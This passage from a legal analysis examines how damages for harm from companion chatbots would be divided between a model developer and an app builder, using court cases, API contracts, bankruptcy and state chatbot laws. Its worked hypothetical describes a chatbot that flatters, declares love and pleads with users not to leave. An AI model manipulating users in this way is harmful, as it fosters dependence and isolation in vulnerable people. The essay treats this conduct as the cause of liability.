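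The percentages came from a third form, the court's *Verdict Form* on damages. It listed only Meta and YouTube, whose shares had to add up to 100%, and had no line for Snap, TikTok or anyone in K.G.M.'s family. The 70% is therefore Meta's share of the responsibility the jury divided between the two companies, not the share of K.G.M.'s problems that Meta caused.

#### After the verdict

Both companies asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she heard their arguments in early June. YouTube argued that likes, notifications and curated feeds are speech, and that no evidence showed it had believed its service was harming young people (*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). Meta argued that the evidence repeatedly tied K.G.M.'s problems to the posts she saw (KSL, *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction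 verdict*).

Kuhl denied every motion on 9 June and upheld the punitive award (MLex, *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict*, 2026). She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed less than a week later (Talk 650 KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). Causation is likely to be an issue on appeal, because the companies have argued throughout that no reliable evidence connects particular features to these illnesses. A judge who upholds a verdict decides only that a reasonable jury could have reached it, so Kuhl's ruling does not establish that infinite scrolling causes depression.

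#### How far it helps with two firms

Meta and YouTube are rivals, and neither supplied the other. Each ran a complete product that K.G.M. could have used without the other, so the jury could compare how much she used each one and what each did to keep her using it. In the example, every message the user received came through both M's model and B's app, so the user's hours can't be divided between them. The 70/30 split therefore doesn't show how to divide damages between a model developer and an app builder.

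The separate forms are more useful. A jury in a case against M and B could answer the same questions about each. If it decided that M's conduct was not a substantial factor in causing the harm, M would have no liability to divide.

### The rules for dividing damages

Under several liability, each firm pays only its own share of the loss, so the injured person bears the share of any firm that cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the whole award from any liable firm. That firm can then try to recover the others' shares from them, but it bears the loss if they cannot pay.

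Florida, where *Garcia* arose, has mostly abolished joint and several liability. Some states, including Texas in most cases, keep it only for defendants who bear more than half of the responsibility. A developer found 30% responsible in Texas would therefore usually owe only 30% of the damages.

In California, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic damages, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but each pays only its own percentage of noneconomic damages, such as pain and emotional distress. The percentage rule comes from Proposition 51, which voters adopted in June 1986 and which became section 1431.2 of the Civil Code, according to FindLaw's *Limiting the Application of Proposition 51*. Its purpose was to stop plaintiffs from collecting large awards for suffering from whichever defendant had the most money.

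Relational harm is mostly emotional, so in many cases Proposition 51 would work almost like several liability. EPIC's *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) described K.G.M.'s $3 million as damages for pain and suffering. If all of it was for pain and suffering, the court could not have made Meta cover YouTube's share, even if YouTube had been unable to pay.

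#### The exception for one chain of distribution

In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corp* (1997), the California Court of Appeal held that a strictly liable firm cannot use Proposition 51 to reduce what it owes an injured person by blaming others in the same product's chain of distribution. Shawn Wimberly was badly hurt when the front fork of his mountain bike broke. Derby had distributed the fork, and another company had welded it defectively. Derby wanted the jury to compare the two companies' fault, which might have cleared Derby of all the noneconomic damages, but the court refused.

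Strict liability is meant to put the loss on sellers, who can spread it through their prices, as HPY Law's *Caught Between a Rock and a Hard Law* explains. If Derby could have shifted liability to the welder, Wimberly would have had to find the welder and hope that it could pay.

In *Bostick v. Flex Equipment Co.* (2007), the California Court of Appeal followed *Wimberly*. Gregory Bostick had settled with a Gold's Gym before trial, and the court let the equipment maker subtract the entire settlement from the award. If B's insurer paid the user $200,000 to settle and *Wimberly* applied, M would owe $200,000 less.

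*Wimberly* is limited to a single product. In *Arena v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1998), the California Court of Appeal held a supplier of raw asbestos strictly liable but still applied Proposition 51, because when a worker is exposed to several firms' asbestos products, a jury can divide the injury among those products.

The exception covers M only if the court treats the app as a product and M is in the same chain as B. The app must be a product because *Wimberly* concerns strict liability, and an ordinary negligence claim like K.G.M.'s falls under Proposition 51. Chase (2013), in *Looking for component part liability in defective products*, says that a component maker counts as part of the chain for the finished product. The user would argue that M and B belong to one chain, since there was one app and one injury.

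M would reply that the component rule already protects it from liability for the farewell, which B added. That reply is strong, and *Wimberly* fits B much better than M. B sold the whole app, so it could not escape the noneconomic damages by blaming M's training. But B cannot pay in the example, so the exception helps the user less against B than it would against M, even though it applies more clearly to B.

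### The calculation for the example app

Suppose the user's loss is $2 million, of which $0.5 million is economic and $1.5 million is noneconomic. The jury puts 60% of the fault on B, 30% on M and 10% on the user, and B has no money.

Under several liability, M pays 30% of $2 million, which is $600,000.

Under Proposition 51, M is jointly liable for the economic damages, which are $450,000 after subtracting the user's 10% share. M also pays 30% of the $1.5 million in noneconomic damages, another $450,000, for a total of $900,000.

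Under joint and several liability, M pays $1.8 million, which is everything except the user's own 10%. M would pay the same amount in California if *Wimberly* applied to it, because a user's own fault still reduces the award in a strict liability case.

Some apportionment schemes use a fourth rule that divides an insolvent firm's share among everyone else at fault, including the injured person. M's 30% share of the fault is three times the user's 10%, so M would take on three-quarters of B's $1.2 million and pay $1.5 million in all.

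| Rule | M pays | B's unpaid share that falls on M | B's unpaid share that falls on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $600,000 | None | $1.2 million |
| California's mixed rule | $900,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| Reallocation | $1.5 million | $900,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $1.8 million | $1.2 million | None |

M can ask B to repay whatever it covered on B's behalf, but that right is worth nothing while B has no money.

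The rule also determines what the parties will argue about. Under several liability, each percentage point of fault shifted from M to B saves M $20,000, so M has a strong reason to blame B, which may not be at the trial. Under California's mixed rule, each point saves M $15,000. Under joint and several liability, shifting fault to B saves M nothing, and M's only reason to argue with the user about percentages is to raise the user's own share.

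The division between economic and noneconomic loss matters only under the mixed rule. If $1.5 million of the loss were economic, for example because the user needed years of care, M would pay $1.35 million for that part and $150,000 for the rest, a total of $1.5 million. The lawyers therefore have good reason to document therapy, lost earnings and interrupted education carefully.

### What should set the percentages

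The 60/30/10 split is an assumption, and a jury would need a basis for setting the percentages. The American Law Institute's restatement on apportioning liability, published in 2000, directs the jury to consider how each party behaved, including its awareness of the risk, and how strongly that behaviour was connected to the harm. The parties could argue for different splits based on control, knowledge, profit or causal weight.

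Causal weight depends on how the jury counts, even though it looks like the most objective of these. Suppose that, leaving aside the user's own 10%, half of the injury came from the farewell, for which B is responsible, and half from the declarations of love. In the replay, M's model declared love 90 times with the persona and 35 times without it, so a jury might assign M 35/90, or 39%, of the half that came from the declarations. That gives M about 19% of the firms' combined share. But if the jury thinks M should have offered a setting that would have prevented all the declarations, M's share rises to 50%. M's 30% in the example is a third of the firms' combined 90%, which falls between 19% and 50%.

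Neither figure is a measurement of injury. A single declaration in the first week may have mattered more than 50 in the eighth month.

Control should count for more when the safer choice was cheap. B could have deleted a sentence from its prompt for $0.4 million and prevented as much harm as M's $1 million setting, which is a good reason to give B the larger share. But M's percentage should not rise merely because M hosts the model and could have ended B's access. Nearly every developer that sells an API has that power, so it does not distinguish careless developers from careful ones.

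Knowledge is a better basis for dividing the damages between M and B. M did not share its testers' findings with B, and B never checked how else its plea affected users. If M had warned B, or B had hidden its prompt from M, their shares should be quite different, even though the user would have received the same messages.

Profit is the weakest basis for dividing compensatory damages. The income from a heavy user did not cause the harm, and a firm that lost money on a dangerous feature would be no less at fault. Profit is relevant to punitive damages, but a jury sets those for each firm's own conduct, so M would not have to pay B's punitive damages under any of the rules in the table.

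## Contracts, insurance and firms that cannot pay

A judgment fixes what M and B each owe the user, but not who ends up paying. M's contract with B may oblige B to reimburse M, and B's insurer may pay on B's behalf. If B has neither money nor insurance, either M pays B's share or the user bears that loss.

### Who indemnifies whom

An indemnity is a promise, usually in a contract, to cover another party's losses. Under the standard contracts of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the app builder indemnifies the developer against most injury claims.

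Under the services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025, a customer must defend OpenAI against any outsider's claim related to the customer's application and pay the damages. OpenAI's own promise to the customer covers only intellectual property claims. Its *Service terms* (2026) extend that promise to the model's output, but again only for infringement. So a developer with these terms might pay if a novelist sues B because the chatbot copied a book, but B pays if the user sues because the chatbot begged them to stay. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, a version dated January 2026 has replaced the agreement and keeps the intellectual property promise. Lawyers should check the customer's promise in whichever version the two firms signed.

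Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* nominally require less. The customer covers claims related to its "inputs", or to uses that break Anthropic's rules. But inputs include everything the customer and its users send to the model, including B's system prompt and the user's messages, so a developer could argue that almost any claim over a conversation is related to them. B would reply that this reading makes the words about rule-breaking redundant. Google's general API terms (2021) raise the same difficulty, because business customers must cover claims arising from any content they or their users send through the API.

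| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the app builder covers | Any related to its application | Any related to inputs or rule-breaking use | Misuse, rule-breaking and content sent through the API |
| Claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None in its general API terms |
| Cap on the developer's other liability to the app builder | Fees for 12 months, with exceptions | Fees for 12 months | Fees for 6 months |

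The liability caps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms do not apply to indemnities. If M used similar terms and B paid it $200,000 a year, B could owe M millions over one lawsuit. But if M's silence about the growing affection ruined B's business, B could ordinarily recover no more than $200,000.

Under California's mixed rule for dividing damages, M paid the user $900,000, of which $300,000 was B's share. Without a contract, M could ask B only for the $300,000. Under an indemnity with OpenAI's wording, it could ask for the whole $900,000, including the part the jury assigned to M's own conduct. B would resist, because courts are often reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering the protected firm's own negligence unless the wording is clear.

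M might not want to use the indemnity anyway. In both OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts, the firm that pays also controls the defence and chooses the lawyers. M's best argument against the user is that B wrote the instruction to plead, and lawyers working for B are unlikely to press it. If B is nearly broke, M would probably do better to defend itself.

A version of OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers, approved in April 2026, leaves out the customer's indemnity. But federal agencies generally cannot lawfully promise open-ended indemnities, so this is poor evidence that a small companion app could negotiate the same change.

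### Why the contract does not bind the user

The user never agreed to M's API terms, and the claim against M is a tort claim, so neither B's promise nor the cap is a defense to it. M has to pay what the court orders and then try to recover the money from B.

The user cannot enforce the contract either. Google's API terms, for instance, expressly give outsiders no rights. The user's lawyers should still ask for the contract, because a rule against manipulative apps helps show that M foresaw them.

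The user accepted B's terms of service. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, the seller of a new product cannot use a disclaimer to defeat a valid claim for physical injury. An arbitration clause is a bigger obstacle, because it could move the case from a jury to a private arbitrator. M did not sign B's terms but might still ask a court to let it rely on them.

### The developers' rules for companion apps

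None of the three developers bans companion apps for adults outright. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid promoting self-harm, manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities, but have no rule on adult companionship. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids erotic chats, as well as products that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their decisions. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers self-harm and sexually explicit content but does not mention emotional dependence.

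B's romantic persona could therefore comply with all three sets of rules if it avoided sexual content. The pleading farewell is harder to defend under OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules. B could argue that the farewell does not impair anyone's decisions, but the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues suggests that it keeps people from acting on them. Breaking the rules could affect B's finances as well as its access to the models, because it brings a claim clearly within all three indemnities.

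The rules for minors differ much more. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) bar any app that people under 18 are likely to use, which rules out a talking toy. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement let minors use a customer's app with a parent's consent. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI also released safety instructions that developers can adopt for teenagers, covering risks such as romantic roleplay. OpenAI called them a starting point and did not guarantee that they would keep teenagers safe.

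In its guidelines, Anthropic asks organisations serving minors to use age checks, filters and monitoring, because it considers such organisations "best situated" to know how their users behave. M would make the same argument about B. But Anthropic also says it may supply these customers with a child-safety system prompt. Google lets customers choose safety settings and may review apps that use looser ones. Both practices support the user's case on design, because they show that a developer can offer protections to one group of customers without retraining its model for everyone.

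### FoloToy and the duty to monitor

The best-known case of a developer cutting off an app builder involves Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. The consumer group PIRG tested Kumma and other toys with built-in chatbots for its annual toy-safety report, *Trouble in Toyland*, published in November 2025. Kumma told the researchers where to find dangerous household objects and discussed sexual fetishes in detail, and its safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer.

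OpenAI said it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, and the toy maker stopped sales for a safety review. The bear was back on sale before the end of the month, and journalists found that the options for running it included OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models. PIRG's report covered harm the toy might do to a child and did not involve an actual injury, so nobody had a damages claim to test.

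The suspension shows that a developer can act within days once it knows about a problem. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI should have found the problem first. The user's lawyers would argue that it should have, because every conversation passed through OpenAI's servers and a toy is an obvious risk. They could add that OpenAI once checked apps before launch. In November 2022, according to the change log in its usage policies, OpenAI stopped requiring app builders to register their applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead.

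A contractual right to stop someone's work does not usually create a duty to supervise it. Under the older restatement, a company that hires an independent contractor is liable for the contractor's carelessness only if it kept some control over how the contractor did the job. The right to inspect the work or order it stopped is not enough. All three developers reserve the right to suspend customers. If that right alone created a duty, a developer could reduce its liability by giving up the power to cut off a dangerous app.

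A promise to monitor is different because the older restatement also makes a person who undertakes to protect others liable for doing it carelessly, if the carelessness increases the danger or people relied on the protection. Google logs prompts on its paid service for a limited time to detect violations, and Anthropic says it will periodically audit organisations that serve minors. If nobody carried out those audits, a parent who chose a toy because of them could argue that they relied on them. The 19-year-old, who had never heard of M, would find reliance much harder to prove.

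Knowledge is a better basis for the duty than power. Once a complaint or a report like PIRG's reaches M, leaving the app running becomes M's own decision. A duty based on knowledge would give developers a reason to read their complaints, but also a reason not to look for problems, unless a court asked what a reasonable developer in M's position would have checked. Since B told M that it ran a companion app, reading B's system prompt once would have been an easy check.

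### Character.AI's settlements and bankruptcy

In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle suits by families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, including Megan Garcia's. They admitted no liability and did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how the two companies split the payments. That split would have been the nearest thing yet to a market price for a supplier's share of responsibility for relational harm.

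Nine months later, on 12 October, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* gives development costs as the main cause, and Harrison Dupré also reported weak revenue. The lawsuits contributed, but liability for relational harm was not the only cause of the bankruptcy.

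#### What happens to injury claims

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims generally become unsecured creditors, who rank behind lenders with collateral and behind the costs of the bankruptcy case. If an injury or death claim goes to trial, a federal district court, not the bankruptcy judge, decides what it is worth.

Character Technologies owed more than $50 million, according to Law360, and Disney made an opening bid of $20 million. In early December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that a buyer had won with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. A buyer in this kind of sale usually takes the assets free of the seller's old debts, so injured people have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. If the price were $32 million, the debts exactly $50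 million and there were no other assets, creditors would receive an average of 64 cents on the dollar before costs. Unsecured creditors would receive less if lenders held collateral.

The families who settled in January are better off if the companies paid them promptly. A bankrupt company can sometimes recover payments it made to creditors in the 90 days before filing, but a payment made in January falls well outside that period. Any instalment Character Technologies still owed in October would probably be an ordinary unsecured claim.

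States have more freedom than private plaintiffs because the bankruptcy pause does not stop them from enforcing laws that protect the public, though they cannot collect money judgments that way. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the filing, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with unresolved safety and privacy problems. They said the app had more than 20 million monthly users. In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot.

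The company says user data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. That protects children's privacy, but a family that has not yet sued may need those conversations to prove causation. The family's lawyers should ask the bankruptcy court to order the old company to keep them.

#### Google's position

Google may also be a creditor, depending on whether the convertible note it allegedly received in 2023 was still a debt in October. If it was, Google would be competing with injured families for the same money. If the note had become shares, Google would be paid last. The list of debts that the company must file with the court should show which is the case. Bot Mutiny reports that more than 200 parties are on the creditor list, but that does not establish whether Google is one of them.

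Google matters more as a defendant because the pause on lawsuits normally protects only the bankrupt company. A new plaintiff could still sue Google, and their chance of recovering anything substantial could depend on whether Google supplied a defective component or helped to build the app.

An indemnity can delay even that suit. In *A.H. Robins Co. v. Piccinin* (1986), a federal appeals court extended the pause to other defendants, reasoning that a suit against a party the bankrupt company must indemnify is in effect a suit against the company. If B went bankrupt, M could cite the indemnity in its API contract to ask for the same protection.

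The indemnity would then be worth little to M, because bankruptcy law generally makes a firm that shares a debt with the bankrupt company wait for reimbursement until the injured person has been paid in full.

### Why a firm that cannot pay takes too little care

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, analyses the incentives of judgment-proof firms, whose assets are smaller than the harm they may have to pay for. Such a firm cannot lose more than it has, so it treats a $10 million accident as if it cost only the value of the firm's assets. It therefore spends too little on safety, and may run a risky business that it would close if it had to pay for all the harm.

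In the invented figures, B's pleading farewell causes $1.5 million of harm a year, and deleting it would cost $400,000. A firm that had to pay for all the harm would save $1.1 million by deleting it. If B has only $300,000, it can't pay more than that for the harm, so keeping the farewell costs it less than deleting it.

B might keep the farewell even if it had $1 million. As the seller of the whole app, B can also be liable for the $1.5 million of harm from the model's affection. That liability alone exceeds what B owns, so B would go bankrupt with or without the farewell, and spending $0.4 million on safety would gain its owners nothing. In practice, many injured people never sue and cases take years, so B's owners could also withdraw the profits before any judgment.

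#### What this means for the developer

M has assets to lose, so liability can change its behaviour when it no longer changes B's. Suppose M's missing companion setting contributed to the injuries from the farewell, and M is jointly and severally liable for them. M then faces the $1.5 million that B ignores. It could pay for B's $0.4 million fix itself and still save $1.1 million, or refuse to serve B until B removes the farewell. Under several liability, M would bear only its 30% share, or $450,000, which is just $50,000 more than the fix costs.

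This strengthens the case for making developers answer for app builders with no money, but only if M can find the farewell. A developer with thousands of customers would have to check them all, and it might drop the small ones or charge them more. Careful startups would then pay for careless ones, and some would move to open-weight models, where no such checks would apply.

Joint liability also does not help injured users if M's model is sound and M had no part in the app, because M is then not liable under the component rule. And the model developer may be the firm that cannot pay. Character Technologies trained its own model, so holding the model developer liable would not have helped its users, who needed a claim against Google.

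### Insurance and the new AI exclusions

Shavell also considered requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance. Without such a rule, a judgment-proof firm has little reason to insure, because part of the premium would cover losses that its victims would otherwise bear. B has $300,000, and insurance for all the harm its app is expected to cause would cost about $3 million a year.

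Insurance also became harder to find as the lawsuits multiplied. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries arising from generative AI from general liability policies. One clause removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and reputational harm. The *Financial Times* had reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley were asking regulators for permission to offer their own AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its version at that time. Because the Verisk clauses are optional, their release does not show how many policies now contain them. App builders would need to check their own policies, including at each renewal, to know whether they are covered.

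Even a policy without the exclusion may leave some relational harm uncovered. General liability policies typically cover bodily injury, and many courts do not count emotional distress alone as bodily injury. The user's self-harm would probably qualify, but eight months of isolation might not. Policies for software companies cover failures of their products but often exclude bodily injury, so B could buy both kinds and still have a gap in coverage. California also does not allow insurers to cover punitive damages.

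M could make insurance a condition of access for companion apps. None of the three standard contracts does this in its indemnity and liability clauses. Suppose B had $1 million of cover for the user's injury, and the user applied it first to the $900,000 of noneconomic damages that only B owes, then put the remaining $100,000 towards the economic damages. M would pay $800,000 instead of $900,000, and the user would collect the full $1.8 million instead of half. Nearly all the benefit goes to the user, so under California's rule M has little reason of its own to insist on insurance. Under joint and several liability, the same policy would save M the whole $1 million.

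## What existing and proposed statutes assign to each firm

A legislature can change these results by putting a duty on a particular firm or by rewriting the rules on who pays. California's AB 316 applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, but most recent state laws on companion chatbots bind only an "operator", roughly the firm that offers the chatbot to the public. B is an operator under all of these chatbot laws, but whether M is one depends on a few words in each definition.

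### Who counts as an operator

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines an operator as anyone who offers a companion chatbot platform to users in California. M supplies B with a model, which probably doesn't count as a platform. The user's lawyers could argue that M is an operator because the app would stop working without it, but that argument would also make B's internet provider an operator.

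The definition of a companion chatbot is much wider. It covers AI systems that give human-like replies and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think it probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. So if M also ran its own consumer chatbot, it could be the operator of that chatbot and still fall outside the statute for B's product.

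Washington's legislature considered covering developers but later decided against it. As first filed, *House Bill 2225* (2025) applied to any firm that "makes available, develops, or controls access to" a companion chatbot. It exempted general-purpose models, except those that a firm offered, configured or deployed as companions, or that behaved as companions. That exception might have brought M under the bill, because its model sometimes declares love even without B's persona.

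The version that passed in March 2026, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), contains neither the word "develops" nor the exemption. The user's lawyers could argue that deleting the exemption left models covered. M has the better argument, because legislators no longer needed to exempt developers once they had removed them from the definition. The words "controls access" remain, but although M can cut off B's access to the model, it does not control the public's access to the chatbot.

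The user's lawyers have a stronger argument against M under New York's 2025 law. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), as copied in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, defines an operator as anyone who "operates for or provides an AI companion to a user". M runs the model each time the user sends a message, so it arguably operates the companion. M would point out that the law defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue, and that B added the memory and the persona.

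The New York definition also lists affiliates and beneficial owners, which could matter for a spun-out firm and its investors. It is unclear whether this covers every beneficial owner of a firm that runs a companion or only owners that run or provide the companion themselves. Neither reading affects M, because M has no stake in B.

### What operators owe to adults

B's duties towards adults are modest. In California, B must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including by referring users to a crisis service. From July 2027, it must also tell the state each year how many referrals it made. New York requires a similar protocol and a reminder, at the start and every three hours, that the user is not talking to a human. Washington requires much the same from January 2027, plus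 reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human.

None of the three laws forbids a chatbot from pleading with an adult user who says goodbye. Washington's comes closest, because it prohibits output that conflicts with the disclosure that the chatbot is artificial. A lawyer could argue that "I need you" conflicts with that disclosure, but a chatbot can claim to need someone without claiming to be human.

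The statutes differ more in their remedies than in their duties. In California, a person injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. If the 19-year-old had told the chatbot about wanting to self-harm and B had no protocol, this claim could be valuable.

In Washington, a violation counts as an unfair practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets private people sue. LexBlog notes that the bill includes no statutory damages, which are fixed sums a plaintiff can collect without proving a loss. More importantly, the Act compensates only injuries to business or property, and the state's Supreme Court held in *Ambach v. French* (2009) that personal injuries do not qualify. The user might recover the subscription fees, but nothing for eight months of isolation or the hospital stay.

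Only New York's attorney general can enforce the state's 2025 law, which carries civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, paid into a suicide prevention fund. At the maximum rate, B's $300,000 would cover 20 days of penalties. A penalty might persuade B to fix its app, but it would also leave B with less money to compensate the people it hurt.

#### Other states

Twelve states had passed chatbot safety laws by July 2026, most recently Hawaii, as LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists the others as California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

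Oregon's SB 1546 is the most useful to an injured person because it combines a private claim with statutory damages. Its definition of a companion is narrower than California's or Washington's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026), Oregon's definition depends on signs of a relationship, such as memory and emotional engagement, while the other two depend on what the system can do. B's app meets either test, but a general-purpose assistant might not meet Oregon's.

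Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on the same day in January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Idaho's and Nebraska's follow in July, according to a list of statutes from WashU Law. Eichen and Leong report that Colorado will require firms to estimate the ages of people who use any publicly available conversational AI.

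### Features that states ban only for minors

Three of the 2026 laws ban the features in B's app for users under 18. California's governor signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law, on 10 September, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. Washington's HB 2225 has its own list of banned techniques. New York's second statute, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), became law on 28 October and takes effect in January 2027.

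| Feature of B's app | California | Washington | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | No flattery out of proportion to the context | No excessive praise meant to build attachment | No flattery or sycophancy |
| Claims of love and feeling | No claims to feel emotion | No building of romantic bonds | No suggestion that it feels human emotions |
| Romantic role | No simulated romantic interest | No imitation of a romantic partnership | No implied personal relationship |
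| Lasting memory | Off unless a parent turns it on, with some exceptions at 16 and 17 | No rule | No use of personal matters from earlier sessions |
| Pleading farewell | No discouraging breaks | No simulated distress when a user wants to leave | No emotional appeals |

Flattery and much of the affection begin in M's post-training, but all three laws hold B responsible for them. LaCasse describes New York's law as barring "developers" from designing such chatbots, but the text binds only operators, which it defines as firms that provide the chatbot to a user. It also omits the words "operates for", which gave the user's lawyers an argument against M under the 2025 law.

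California and Washington require B to take "reasonable measures" to prevent these behaviours, so B could comply by filtering replies or renting a model less prone to them. New York prohibits a firm from providing the features to any user it has not properly verified as an adult. An app builder that rents a flattering model could therefore break the law because of how another firm trained it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that the banned behaviours are "broadly worded and somewhat undefined". That is a fair criticism of the rule on flattery in particular, because it is unclear whether a model that praises a child's homework breaks the rule.

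Adam's Law also requires B to assess the risks to children before it releases a chatbot or materially changes one. If M replaces its model with a warmer version, B may have to repeat the assessment. The statute does not entitle B to see M's test results, so B would have to bargain for them.

#### Adults whose age nobody checked

Two of these laws, though meant to protect children, could also protect the 19-year-old. An operator in California must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. In New York, B may provide features banned for minors only to users it has verified as adults by an approved method. If B asked only for a date of birth, it would violate New York's rule by offering its romantic persona even to a 19-year-old.

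But the user could not sue on either ground. Adam's Law gives a private claim only to a child who suffers actual harm, or to the child's parent or guardian, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Only the attorney general can enforce New York's second law, and can seek damages as well as penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

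California law requires independent safety audits but exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. The exemption would cover B, whose lack of assets gives it the weakest reason to take care. California's older duties towards minors, such as a break reminder every three hours, end when Adam's Law takes effect in January 2027, but most of their replacements don't start until six months later, in July.

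#### New York's limits on shifting liability

New York's second law voids any contract term that shifts liability to someone in exchange for access to an operator's products or services. This most obviously applies to B's terms of service, but it might also affect M's API contract, in which B promises to cover M's losses. If M is not an operator, the provision does not affect that promise, and M has little liability under the law to pass on. If a court decided that M is an operator because it provides the chatbot, M would become liable and lose its indemnity for that liability.

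The law also makes affiliated companies jointly and severally liable if they arranged their corporate structure to unreasonably avoid liability and the arrangement would frustrate recovery. This could help the state recover from a parent company that had put a risky app in a subsidiary with no assets. M and B are unrelated firms with a contract, so this provision would not make M pay what B owes.

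### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would cover M directly. It would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems, including emotional distress. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. BillTrack50's *US S2937* (2025) lists it as in committee since the day it was introduced, with no later step.

Under the bill, a developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises, and for unreasonably dangerous defects even without proof of carelessness. The bill defines an AI system as software, including software within other software, so M could no longer argue that its model is a service. "Design" includes unexpected behaviours that appear in the product, so it would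 not help M to show that nobody had planned the declarations of love. The user would normally still have to identify a reasonable alternative design.

#### When a deployer is treated as a developer

A deployer uses or operates an AI system, for itself or for others to use. It is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system, or if it intentionally uses the system contrary to its intended use and this causes the harm. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated and that alters the system's purpose, function, design or intended use. Changes that only reduce a risk do not count.

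B's persona would probably not qualify. B told M that it was building a companion app, so M anticipated the use. A system prompt also may not count as a change to M's model. Fine-tuning through M's own service would be authorised. Even an app builder that trained the caution out of an open-weight model could argue that the developer had published the model for people to alter.

The pleading farewell fits "intentional misuse" better, especially if M's rules forbid manipulating people, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's do. If a developer specifies no intended use, a court would infer one from its target market and manner of distribution. M would therefore have good reason to publish precise rules, and B to get M's written approval for its design.

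A simpler way to hold B liable is to treat it as a developer of the app as well as a deployer of the model. This is the better reading of the definition of a developer, because B designed, coded and owns the app, which is itself software that uses machine learning. B would point to a clause under which deployers who license a system are not liable "solely by reason of ownership or use". But the user is complaining about an instruction that B wrote, which is more than use.

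That reading matters because, if B were only a deployer and had neither modified nor misused the model, a court would have to dismiss B on request whenever M was in the case and able to pay. M could still argue that its design did not cause the pleading, and the user might then recover nothing for that part of the injury.

#### Shared fault and contracts

If both firms contributed, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording is inconsistent, because joint and several liability normally extends beyond a firm's own portion. On the earlier figures, M would owe $600,000 if courts follow "portion" and $1.8 million if they follow "jointly and severally".

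The bill would also stop developers and deployers from using contracts to waive rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability for harm caused by the system. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary confirms that this covers contracts between the two firms as well as terms offered to consumers. The arbitration clause in B's terms of service would be unenforceable. B could challenge the cap on what M owes it if B's losses came from a user's injury. The effect on an indemnity is less clear. An indemnity leaves M liable to the user and only decides which firm ultimately pays, but B could argue that it unreasonably limits M's liability.

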